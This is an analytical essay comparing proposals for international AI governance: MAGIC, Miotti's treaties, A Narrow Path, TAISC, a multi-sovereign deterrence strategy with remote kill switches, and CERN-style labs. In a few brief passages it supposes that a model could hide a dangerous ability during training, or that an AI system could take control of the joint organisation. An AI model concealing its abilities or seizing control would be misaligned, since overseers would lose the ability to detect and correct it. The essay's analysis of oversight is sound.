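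MAGIC would first build narrow systems for scientific problems, similar to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Medical discoveries from these systems would be easy to share because one more country can use them at almost no extra cost. The laboratory would later move on to general-purpose systems, which, according to the proposal, could automate a large fraction of the economic tasks people now perform. Members would then have to divide profits as well as knowledge. The proposal calls for a mechanism to do this equitably but does not design one.

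The MAGIC proposal's precedents for sharing are of uneven value. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals for which industry had substitutes, whereas MAGIC would have to invent its safe alternative. The proposal also credits TRIPS, the trade agreement on intellectual property, with giving developing countries access to medicines. But TRIPS obliges its members to protect drug patents, and poorer countries had to campaign to secure room for exceptions. States that joined MAGIC on a promise of equitable distribution could be in a similar position.

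### Secrecy and its costs

To keep models from leaking, MAGIC would cut its sensitive systems off from outside networks and run them on specialised encrypted hardware. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the building. Scientists would work in separate compartments, so that few knew the whole project, and would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would face prison for revealing secrets. Non-compete clauses, with no stated time limit, would stop them from doing similar work after they left. A neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China, might host the site.

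The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that determined governments can keep a project secret even when it employs 130,000 people. The public didn't know about the bomb, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed designs to the Soviet Union, the most important rival. The theft of a model's weights would be an even greater loss.

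Some of MAGIC's safety research could itself be dangerous. If staff found a way to get the same capability from a smaller black-box model, an outsider could use the method to make a large model much stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states. The precaution makes sense, but it would leave outsiders with little evidence for checking the laboratory's safety claims.

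Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a rival plan, a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under an international deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants the companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can check their work. That would reveal more methods than MAGIC would, but would let many more people look for mistakes.

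Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising and suppressing research could make it less efficient and inventive, and that a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. As a fallback, they suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but warn that this would make security and control harder. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has favoured a similar network of laboratories.

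Inclusion conflicts with security too. The proposal would let every country join, partly for fairness and partly because a moratorium works better with more members. But each additional nationality in the laboratory adds a possible route for leaks. The proposed compromise is to include many countries in the moratorium but restrict participation in the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose scientists based on expertise, conflicts of interest and security, with as much international representation as possible. Many members would give up the right to build frontier AI without being able to see what MAGIC was building on their behalf.

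### Does oversight during training require a monopoly?

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that no weaker arrangement would be enough. Advanced AI might improve rapidly during training, so an audit of the finished model could come too late. Someone must therefore watch the training constantly and be able to abort it. They conclude that governments must concentrate development in one facility and ban it elsewhere.

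The premise about rapid improvement is plausible, but its importance depends on how fast the improvement is. A large training run lasts weeks or months, and developers can pause it to test intermediate versions of a model. Audits after training would fail if a dangerous ability emerged between tests, or if a model could conceal it or act on it before training ended. Nobody can rule out these possibilities, so a cautious regime would act before the final audit.

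Constant observation might still miss dangerous abilities. To support its claim that current models have hidden abilities, the MAGIC paper quotes the head of Anthropic as saying that developers must deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. If so, watching the training would not reveal those abilities, and a laboratory cut off from the internet would have even less chance of finding them. MAGIC would replace black-box models with ones that people can understand, so the value of its oversight depends on research that has not yet succeeded.

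The weakest step in the argument is from constant oversight to a single builder, because inspectors with the power to stop a training run could work in several licensed laboratories. A bill described by the Office of Senator Sanders would have an American agency monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise their removal. Miotti's own draft treaty would require each state to show that it could halt a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the limit, so governments could intervene during training without building the systems themselves.

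The analogies used to support MAGIC also point towards licensing or prohibition. The MAGIC paper notes that governments can regulate biological weapons without first building them. But those weapons are illegal for everyone, and no world laboratory is licensed to make them. In TIME, Miotti compared MAGIC with the high-security laboratories that study lethal pathogens, though many countries have such laboratories, each under supervision. He also cited CERN as a precedent. CERN controls access to its own accelerator, but any country with enough money may build another.

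States also do not need a monopoly to halt development. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines an agreement in which signatories would prohibit superintelligence and limit the FLOP used in training. They would not have to enforce the prohibition on countries outside the agreement, but would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so. A laboratory like MAGIC would add a way to continue research during such a halt and perhaps to end it.

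A better argument for the monopoly is that it removes competition. If ten laboratories competed, their inspectors would face constant pressure to approve the next training run, because any delay would help a rival. Ten sites would also give thieves more chances than one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also lists less racing and more time to manage risks among the possible advantages of a monopoly, and abuse of power and reduced innovation among the possible disadvantages of centralisation. Whether the advantages outweigh the disadvantages depends on how the monopoly is governed, which is the least developed part of the MAGIC proposal.

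### A monopoly without a constitution

Hausenloy and colleagues provide no council, voting rule or procedure for choosing a director. They do not say who could order staff to abort a training run or who would command the guards. They write that smaller states, which would otherwise be bystanders, could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but membership entitles a country to a share of the benefits without giving it a vote on decisions.

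This makes MAGIC the clearest case of concentrated authority among recent proposals. If its research succeeded, one organisation would have the only AI able to do much of the world's paid work. Its authority would still depend on states, which would enforce the moratorium and control the chips. A country that dominated the chip supply could check the laboratory's power by cutting off its chips, but few countries could do this. Most members could do little more than stop cooperating.

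A single site in Singapore would also lack the protection that the Acheson-Lilienthal report sought by spreading plants among countries, although the fallback network of laboratories would restore some of it.

Miotti's draft treaty fills several of the gaps. It would take effect sixty days after the second country ratified it, and the parties would then negotiate the creation of an international agency.

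| | MAGIC, October 2023 | Miotti's draft treaty, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | None | None |
| Changing the thresholds | Lower them over time; no procedure | Conference at least once a year; the agency would adjust them once it exists |
| Outside review | An auditing body or scientific observatory "could be complementary" | Independent evaluators in member states, under a protocol still to be negotiated; none for the agency |
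| Withdrawal | None | Six months' notice, for extraordinary events that jeopardise a country's supreme interests |
| Expiry | None | None; the agency may lift the ban |
| Disputes between members | None | Negotiation or other peaceful means |

The yearly conference and the withdrawal clause are improvements, and the draft treaty would also protect whistleblowers. But the agency would combine three jobs that should be separate: enforcing the ban, studying highly powerful AI, and lifting the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The people who wanted to build these systems would judge whether building them was safe. An obvious remedy would be to leave that judgment to an outside panel or a supermajority vote of the members.

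MAGIC relies less on confident master planning. The paper presents its plan as one possible scenario among several, and expects thresholds to change and research to stop if the evidence is poor. Its main gamble is that provably safe AI is achievable and that a single programme, working in secret, is a good way to find it. Miotti's treaty also has a small problem because it fixes a technical detail. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but most large-scale training uses lower precision, and a lawyer could argue that those operations do not count.

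The plan deliberately excludes nearly all outsiders from work above the threshold. Companies, universities, open-source developers and governments would all have to stop such work, and non-members would also lose access to chips. Outside researchers could still work on the theory of safety, and in one version of the plan they could use a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that MAGIC would lend remotely while monitoring its use. This would allow some independent thinking, but MAGIC would set the terms even though it is the body that would most need independent criticism.

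In fairness, the paper is a six-page sketch that explicitly leaves aside political feasibility and the legal rules for enforcing the ban. But the rules for voting and withdrawal are harder to postpone, because the United States and China would need to know them before deciding whether to join. In the paper's scenario, the United States and a few other countries would first impose their own moratoria, then turn these into a treaty and found MAGIC. This reverses the order of the Baruch Plan, because American companies would stop first and the United States would have to trust China to follow.

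### Miotti's call for a ban in 2026

Miotti later founded the campaign group ControlAI, and by 2026 he was asking for a prohibition. In June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he proposed a treaty that named no joint laboratory and required each member to prevent the development of superintelligence on its own territory, under a system of "trust but verify". If anyone outside the group tried to develop it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between their intelligence services. On 23 September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

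This ban is narrower than MAGIC's, which would have stopped everyone else from training above 10^24 FLOP. Companies could still build powerful AI as long as it fell short of superintelligence, but someone would have to decide in advance which projects might cross that line. Leahy and Alfour, Miotti's colleagues at ControlAI, therefore propose also regulating and monitoring what they call precursors, including computing power and current AI systems.

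In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI still expects countries to act at home before they agree on a treaty. But it has become more cautious about what one country should give up alone. Leahy and Alfour support national bans on superintelligence but oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States, which they call unilateral disarmament. They want limits on precursors to take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined. This addresses a weakness in MAGIC's route, where the first countries to stop would have put themselves at a disadvantage without knowing who would follow.

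The campaign puts its own chance of winning an international ban at about 10 percent with $50 million a year, and about 30 percent with $500 million, according to Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They admit that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers in Britain asked Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, but the government said this was not the right approach.

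Miotti has dropped the monopoly from his immediate demands, but it is not entirely clear whether he has abandoned it or postponed it. In June he wrote that no technical solution was in sight that would keep humans in control of AIs vastly smarter than themselves, and he set no condition for ending the ban. On that view, a laboratory for building such AIs has no useful purpose at present. But he did not reject a future laboratory, and he left open who, if anyone, might build superintelligence later. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he wrote with others in 2024, still included a shared laboratory.

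Other supporters of a ban do attach a condition. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, the former British defence secretary Des Browne recalls signing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objected that nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it. According to Marketing AI Institute, he concluded that such a ban would require a "sanctioned venue" where governments built it together, which he thought might be the worst possible way to develop it.

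Ball's objection is strong if proof requires a working superintelligence, but weaker if researchers can learn enough from theory and less capable systems, which is roughly what MAGIC's staff would have tried first. Even then, governments that wanted to lift the ban would have to decide who could build the first superintelligence and who could stop them.

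## Treaty plans that add a shared laboratory to a worldwide limit on training

Some treaty plans would cap the size of training runs for everyone except a laboratory that the member states run together. MAGIC has the same structure, but its designers began with the laboratory and left most of the treaty for later. Three other plans begin with binding rules for states, and they differ most in how far the joint laboratory may exceed the cap and who can stop it.

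### A Narrow Path and its research unit

Miotti published *A Narrow Path* in 2024 with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They wanted countries to agree to keep anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years, so that no single power would impose the ban on the rest. In Phase 0 of their plan, countries pass domestic laws against AI that nobody can control. In Phase 1, they set up international institutions so that these laws survive rivalry between states and secret projects by rogue groups. In Phase 2, researchers use the time gained to develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and to engineer AI that is safe by design.

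The controls come in several layers, in case one fails. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), developers would need licences based on compute thresholds and would have to justify the safety of their systems. They could not build certain capabilities at all, such as AI that improves itself.

A rough calculation shows that compute thresholds alone could not sustain a twenty-year ban. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the low end of Barnett's range, it would grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion over that time. A capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would then take a single H100 chip about seven seconds. That pace would probably not last, especially if a treaty slowed research. But even if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, one chip could reach the same capability in about three months. A twenty-year ban therefore depends mostly on its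 limits on research.

Those limits are also the most disputed part of the plan. One rule forbids AIs from improving other AIs. To keep it from covering ordinary software, Miotti and his co-authors apply it only to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. One reader replied that this still covers nearly all useful AI, because developers find the weights of systems such as ChatGPT by optimisation. Another reader thought the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to make a difference.

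GUARD, the plan's joint research unit, could exceed the training thresholds that bind everyone else. One commenter saw it as a Manhattan Project for AI with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make the plan more acceptable to industry. The revenue would make GUARD less dependent on its members' budgets. But shareholders would want larger models sooner, and that commercial pressure is one of the main reasons for a ban.

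In the same discussion, one reader understood the plan to mean that the developer or the company supplying the computing power would shut down a dangerous model, at least until chips have built-in controls. Either company would lose money by shutting down the model and might hesitate, so the reader proposed giving the kill switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. This division is sensible because the regulator has no sales to lose and the threat of a lawsuit would discourage careless use.

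A regulator can reassure other countries only if it is independent of the developers. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, written for a policy exercise in finding weaknesses in such plans, concludes that the treaty would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. If one party controls both the regulator and the laboratories, other countries would have little reason to trust the regulator's licences and would need their own inspectors.

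Some members may also want to leave before the twenty years are over. *Article XV* of MIRI's draft treaty, which has no end date, lets a state withdraw on the same grounds as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the state must help the treaty's agency certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. If the state cooperated, this would prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but few governments would consider it a meaningful right to withdraw, because they would still be unable to do what the treaty mainly prohibits.

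### The 2023 draft treaty and its ceiling

Bilge earlier drafted the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), which also includes a joint laboratory but sets a limit on the laboratory itself. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and no one could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory would also study AI safety and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

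The lower limit is strict enough that inspectors would have to watch fairly small clusters, since a hundred H100s would reach it in about a month. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower limit, and does not ban such models. Reaching the laboratory's ceiling would take about 25,000 H100s running for a month. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would have been just below it, so in 2023 the laboratory could have matched the best existing model but could not have trained a much larger one.

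This ceiling partly answers a basic objection to plans of this kind. A commenter on *International Treaty for Global Compute Caps* called it a very bad idea to exempt an international consortium from a cap. The commenter argued that the reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that this is as true of an international organisation as of OpenAI or the American military. TAISC would exempt the laboratory only within a range, but training runs at the top of that range would produce more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms have become three times more efficient each year since 2023, a run at the ceiling would now achieve what would have taken about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. Keeping the laboratory's capability at its original level would require lowering its ceiling along with everyone else's limit.

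Who can change these thresholds matters as much as where they are set. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues argue that thresholds may need revising as often as every couple of months. States cannot renegotiate a treaty that often, so they would have to delegate the job, as the European Union has done with its AI Office. If they delegated it to the joint laboratory, the laboratory would be judging how dangerous its own work was, which is the same conflict of interest that the agency in Miotti's draft treaty would have.

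The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, would divide the work among several bodies. A council would make the political decisions and a commission would give scientific advice. An agency would set standards and monitor compliance, a laboratory would do joint research, and a separate mechanism would settle disputes. This division would be a better check on power than any in MAGIC, because people who do not run the laboratory would decide what it may build.

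The convention also replaces FLOP limits with levels of risk. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop extreme-risk AI until safety measures were sufficient. These categories fit the concern better than a count of operations does, and they would not become obsolete as algorithms improved. But they are harder to apply than a compute limit, which inspectors can check by counting chips. States could argue for years about whether a model is very dangerous or only fairly dangerous, and Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute does not think current tests can certify a system as safe.

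Countries that give up large training runs will want something in return. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter in favour of a similar treaty, calls for a "CERN for AI Safety" and for access to safe models through APIs, interfaces that let outside programs use a model without having its weights. The signatories expect API access to weaken the incentive to race. It would help countries that mainly want the economic benefits, but would do less for a government that feared being cut off, since whoever runs an API can close it.

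Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty without a joint laboratory. Companies would continue to build models above a compute threshold, and an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. *Article IV* of MIRI's draft similarly lets its agency monitor declared training runs, ask for copies of the unfinished model, and order a pause. States can appeal against excessive delays to the agency's director or Executive Council. Inspectors could interrupt training under either plan, so the reasons for adding a laboratory have to be the safety research it would do and the benefits it would share.

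### Most of the world's frontier compute in a few places

Under the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a plan from 2026, states would move most of the computing power used for frontier AI into a few monitored sites under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. This would include chips for running models as well as training them. AI research above a compute threshold could take place only in facilities that the organisation supervised, beginning with the largest existing training centres. As algorithms improved, the threshold would fall, and the organisation's monopoly would cover more research.

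The strategy's author doubts that lighter treaties would hold. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while employing about 40,000 people in a secret weapons programme, and Western intelligence services did not know how large it was until defectors told them. The author also thinks that states with equally capable AI would still compete to automate their factories and armies, and would remove human oversight wherever it slowed them down. The organisation would therefore monitor all interactions between advanced AI systems and the outside world, and member states would share knowledge of any technology the systems produced.

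Monitoring every use of AI requires much more authority than capping training. If AI does a large part of a country's work, the monitoring body will be able to observe the work of hospitals, ministries and private firms. The strategy would weaken two of the three barriers that Scott thought had restrained planners in liberal democracies: the private sphere and an economy too complex to run from the centre.

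The organisation's institutions would follow those of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), through which six western European countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952. An executive similar to the ECSC's High Authority could act quickly and largely independently of governments. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, national authorities would oversee its operations, and a parliament could dismiss it. It could use advanced AI only for specific purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences. Later it would become mainly a monitoring body, and states would regain control of more computing power under quotas that better reflected population and need.

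The author chose the ECSC partly because France and West Germany set it up quickly despite having recently been at war. Its institutions opened about 26 months after France proposed it in May 1950. That is fast for a treaty but slow for AI, since even at the low estimate a compute threshold would have to fall elevenfold in that time. The author also compares the members' power to halt AI progress to the Council of Ministers' power to constrain the ECSC's High Authority. But the council and the ECSC's assembly acted by voting, and no member had a device for shutting down steelworks. The ECSC treaty also expired after fifty years, as agreed at its founding, whereas the strategy sets no date for the organisation to end or hand back its powers.

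Both the organisation and its members could act against a violation:

| Who acts | What they can do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Cut a member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, then to computing power in general | A vote, with a larger share required for heavier penalties |
| A minority of members | Pause AI progress, even if the organisation objects | A "sufficiently large minority" |
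| A minority of members | Switch off computing facilities remotely | About 30 percent of members, as an illustration |
| A single state | Attack a facility, in the last resort with missiles | Its own decision |

The strategy contains no procedure for leaving. A state that left the organisation and kept chips on its territory would risk having them switched off or bombed. Members are therefore free to stop the project but not to leave it, the opposite of the usual arrangement in international organisations.

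### Can an off-switch do more than a vote?

The strategy's central claim is that states able to halt a project from outside are a stronger check on it than members voting inside it. Its author builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They expect great powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The new strategy would let every participating state make this threat, and would apply it to the joint organisation as well.

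The core of the claim is sound, because a vote against a project's leaders works only if somebody carries it out. If the leaders ignored the vote, or if a faction or an AI system had taken control of the organisation, the losing side would need its own way to stop the computers. An outside switch could also stop chips that a state had seized, where a council decision would have no effect.

But the main outside switch also works by voting. It differs in its low threshold, since about 30 percent of members could trigger it, and in its direct connection to the hardware. If the organisation's own staff built the switches, held the keys and ran the tests, they could also disable the switches. The strategy would have to give those tasks to people whom the organisation does not employ.

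Only the power to attack is wholly independent of a vote, and many countries do not have it. Luxembourg, for example, could not destroy a defended data centre in the United States. Relying on this power would give the final say to the states most able to attack, much as the Security Council's veto gives it to five great powers. The threat of attack could also weaken as the project succeeded, because the organisation would use its AI to develop better cyber-defences and military technology that favours the defender, and these could protect its own sites. The author expects that a leading state would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage. If that is right, the threat would remain a check through the early period and then become unreliable.

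A halt is also a limited tool. Members can use it to stop a training run, but not to choose a better director, distribute benefits fairly, correct a bad safety method or recover weights that somebody has already copied. They would still depend on votes for everything short of an emergency, so they would need a constitution as well as the switch.

### Blackmail and false alarms

A power to shut down a project can be misused. If 30 percent of members can force a shutdown, any six members of a twenty-member organisation could threaten to turn off the computers unless the others gave them larger quotas. The threat would grow as economies came to depend on those computers. Six members could also shut the project down in good faith because of a false report.

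Raising the threshold would reduce these dangers but make a real emergency harder to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the twenty governments has a 10 percent chance of wrongly believing that a safe project is dangerous, and a 40 percent chance of recognising a dangerous one. If they judge independently, a threshold of six produces a false shutdown about 1 percent of the time and stops a dangerous project about 87 percent of the time. A majority threshold of eleven almost eliminates false shutdowns but stops a dangerous project only about 13 percent of the time. Real governments do not judge independently, because allies share intelligence, so one mistaken report could persuade all six at once.

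The author replies that the threshold should be low enough that no coalition can shield a dangerous project, but high enough that no state or handful of states can abuse the switch. It could be set above 50 percent if necessary. This is reasonable for a large organisation, but the author also suggests that a founding coalition could start with only Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, where a single member would be a third of the total. In a group the size of the ECSC, two would be enough to reach that share. A fixed minimum number of states, drawn from more than one alliance, would be safer than a percentage.

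Under the plan, an individual state would attack only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage had failed. No step would follow automatically, so each side would have several chances to back down. The organisation would also place its facilities far from cities to limit deaths. The author calls an announcement of these steps a warning rather than a threat, because the state making it would be demanding safety and not some other gain.

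That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A government that wants more computing power can describe its demand as a matter of security, and may believe it. The strategy relies on this kind of pressure, since France and Britain would announce in advance that they might act against countries that developed advanced AI outside a cooperative arrangement. They would keep the exact thresholds ambiguous, which would leave them free to choose a measured response but would also leave rivals unsure which actions would provoke an attack. The author expects progress after AGI to be fast and hard even for intelligence agencies to follow, which would make officials likely to misjudge each other.

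The strategy's argument that a missile strike need not lead to nuclear war is even weaker. Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without nuclear retaliation, and the author infers that the United States would show similar restraint if France hit an American data centre, partly because France could strike back. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, while a French strike would start a war between two nuclear powers. The author admits to being unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

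States could adopt the collective switch, which seems the more useful part of the idea, without the threat of missile strikes. Many members would lose little by leaving out the strikes, because they could not hit a distant, defended data centre anyway. Forethought's design for a US-led coalition also includes kill switches.

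## A CERN for AGI: the version proposed by Demis Hassabis and others

The treaty plans combine a shared laboratory with a worldwide limit on training, whereas CERN, whose name many advocates borrow, is only a shared laboratory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would like an international body modelled on CERN to take the last steps to AGI. Others have used CERN's name for anything from a public research centre to a monopoly.

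### How CERN works

Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which took effect on 29 September 1954. The convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", mainly on high-energy particles. CERN may not do work for military purposes, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

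Each member state has one vote in the governing Council. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, but two-thirds of all members must agree to approve a major new programme or to appoint or dismiss a director-general. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members, so such a decision needs 17 votes and nine members can block it. Every member must agree to admit a new state or amend the convention. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government.

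Each member's contribution to CERN depends on its national income, averaged over three years, and the Council resets the scale every three years. The Council may cap any one member's share and lower the contributions of poorer members. A member that owes more than its dues for the current and previous years loses its vote unless the Council makes an exception. Members pay only for the programmes they join, but they must join at least one of the basic ones.

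CERN's convention does not prevent a state, university or company from building its own collider, and CERN is supposed to avoid duplicating research that its members' own institutes are doing. Physicists from Finland, a member state, have worked on experiments both at CERN and at the Tevatron, an American collider. Scientists from non-member states can work at CERN too. The United States is an observer for CERN's largest collider, and China has a cooperation agreement. Politics can still affect open physics, though. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the CERN Council suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory in Russia.

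No member could withdraw during the convention's first seven years. Since then, a member has been able to give written notice and leave at the end of the following financial year, subject to any minimum period for the programmes it has joined. Two members have left, both because of money. Yugoslavia struggled to pay its contributions and, according to the timeline in CERN's *Member states*, gave formal notice on 29 September 1961, exactly seven years after the convention took effect. It left at the end of that year, although the clause as now worded would have required it to stay until the end of 1962.

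Spain joined in 1961 and soon needed help with its payments. CERN's *Member states* shows that its contributions for 1964, 1965 and 1966 were reduced by 50, 35 and 20 percent at Spain's request. When Spain asked for a further cut of 35 percent from 1967, CERN's finance committee refused. Spain gave notice, then asked the Council to suspend it while it looked for a way to stay. In June 1969 it reported that it had found none, and Spain's withdrawal was dated from the end of 1968.

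Spain rejoined in 1983, and Serbia and Slovenia, both once part of Yugoslavia, became members in 2019 and 2025. CERN's exit option therefore works, and its terms have been easier in practice than on paper. But neither Spain nor Yugoslavia left with anything that could endanger the other members. A state that left an AGI laboratory might take a copy of the model weights, and its scientists would remember the methods.

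### From a research centre to an island

In a July 2017 *New York Times* essay, the AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed an international project modeled on CERN. He argued that AI was advancing too slowly. A machine that could really read would need better ways to parse sentences, represent knowledge and draw inferences, and he thought each would take a university laboratory a lifetime. Companies had enough money but spent it on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. Marcus pointed to CERN's thousands of scientists and billions of dollars and called for an international mission to teach machines to read and make AI a public good. He did not suggest restricting anyone else's research.

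Company laboratories then did what Marcus had thought unlikely. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was scoring in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam. It used deep learning, which Marcus had considered useless for the kind of knowledge about the world that reading requires. A mission based on his diagnosis might have spent years on the wrong method, but it would have wasted mostly money, because everyone else could still have tried other methods.

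Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than fifty AI start-ups, wrote in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that a few companies were racing towards "God-like AI" without knowing how to make it safe. He used the term for a superintelligent system that learns and develops on its own. His definition of AGI went beyond economically useful work to include any task humans can do and the generation of new scientific knowledge.

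In that essay, which Today in the Markets reposted as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth offered a thought experiment called "The Island". Experts would try to build God-like AI in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and companies could sell the result only once it was provably safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for removing the profit motive from potentially dangerous research and giving the work to an intergovernmental organisation. He also wanted a practical plan to turn the existing companies into a body like CERN, and urged them to consider merging their efforts.

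Hogarth's Island would be a monopoly, as would MAGIC, which was proposed six months later. CERN is a precedent for the intergovernmental ownership but not for the ban on similar work elsewhere. Hogarth also made a closer comparison, to experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which governments regulate strictly and have sometimes halted after accidents. He wanted similar treatment for God-like AI and something more like drug regulation for narrow systems.

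### Brundage's coalition

Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, worked out the idea in more detail in late 2024. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies, possibly at several sites, and eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI. He is unsure whether to keep calling it a "CERN for AI", since people use that phrase for very different plans, but he slightly prefers it to "Manhattan Project for AI", which suggests national and military aims.

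The coalition would start small and work in four overlapping stages:

- Members develop secure chips and data centres, with regular attempts by outside experts to break in. The American National Security Agency might be one of the testers.
- They pool safety research, let rival companies test one another's models, and agree on rules for building more capable ones. The public would help decide how much risk is acceptable, for example whether to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for the next advance.
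- They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human intelligence, testing at agreed milestones.
- They spread the benefits, through remote access to the best models and wider release of weaker ones.

Brundage puts security first because without it, any capability that members pooled would probably be stolen. He suggests that companies start by raising their commitments in turn. Company A might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, company B would match that, and A would then go to 3 percent. In a well-designed process, nobody would have to take a major risk at any one moment.

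The later rounds would make that difficult. If the companies kept tripling their commitments, they would pledge 1, 3, 9, 27 and then 81 percent of their computing power. Whoever moved first in the last round would have committed 81 percent while the other had committed only 27 percent. Smaller steps would narrow the gap, as would Brundage's other suggestion, a contract that binds nobody until enough parties have signed.

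Brundage would decide later whether to ban frontier AI development outside the coalition. Competing with the coalition "may or may not be illegal", depending on how far the project has progressed. Early on, a country that stayed out might be legally free to build frontier AI, and members would only monitor it through their intelligence services. The coalition would rely on having more chips and better engineers than anyone else. This lead would let it slow down for safety without being overtaken, and a reckless small project could not catch up.

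Brundage admits that a lead might not protect against dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, such as the design of new biological weapons, because a slower rival would still reach that level later. He hopes the coalition's AI could help society prepare in the meantime, but accepts that outsiders would limit how long the coalition could wait. Pressure to ban rival projects would therefore grow just as the coalition reached the most dangerous stage.

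### Hassabis's wish and its conditions

Hassabis has described his version in interviews rather than in a charter. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause on bigger models if every other large AI company in the world would join. "I think so," he replied. He said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate as AGI came close, and that he sometimes talked about "an international CERN equivalent for AI". In it, the world's best scientists would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", and philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people want from the technology. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an account of the exchange by the writer Robert Wright.

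Chang's question already assumed that every large competitor would stop, and Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He said that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment" and that this would have to change.

Wright remarked that this was easy for Hassabis to say, because nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. That is fair, but a conditional promise can still be useful. If several company heads each say publicly that they would stop if the others did, governments learn that an agreement would meet less resistance than they feared. Brundage's contract would make such statements binding.

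Hassabis is less clear about what he wants the world to agree on. The agreement could set common minimum standards for companies that continue to build AGI separately, which would require no joint laboratory. He also did not say whether a developer that refused to join would have to stop building AGI. His demand for worldwide agreement suggests that nobody important would be left outside, but it does not settle whether developers could refuse without being punished.

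If governments could not cooperate, Hassabis would turn to the heads of the laboratories. According to Stellar Moments' summary of the Bloomberg interview, he said he was on good terms with nearly all of them and mentioned close work with Anthropic on safety and security. Personal trust is useful in an emergency, but companies replace their leaders. Brundage suspects that companies would also need special permission from governments for some kinds of cooperation, because antitrust law has no exception for safety.

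By July, Hassabis was making a more concrete proposal, centred on the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a manifesto in which he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and asked the United States to create an AI Standards Body. It would be modelled on FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street firms under government oversight. The AI body would examine frontier models before release, at the laboratories' expense, and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous.

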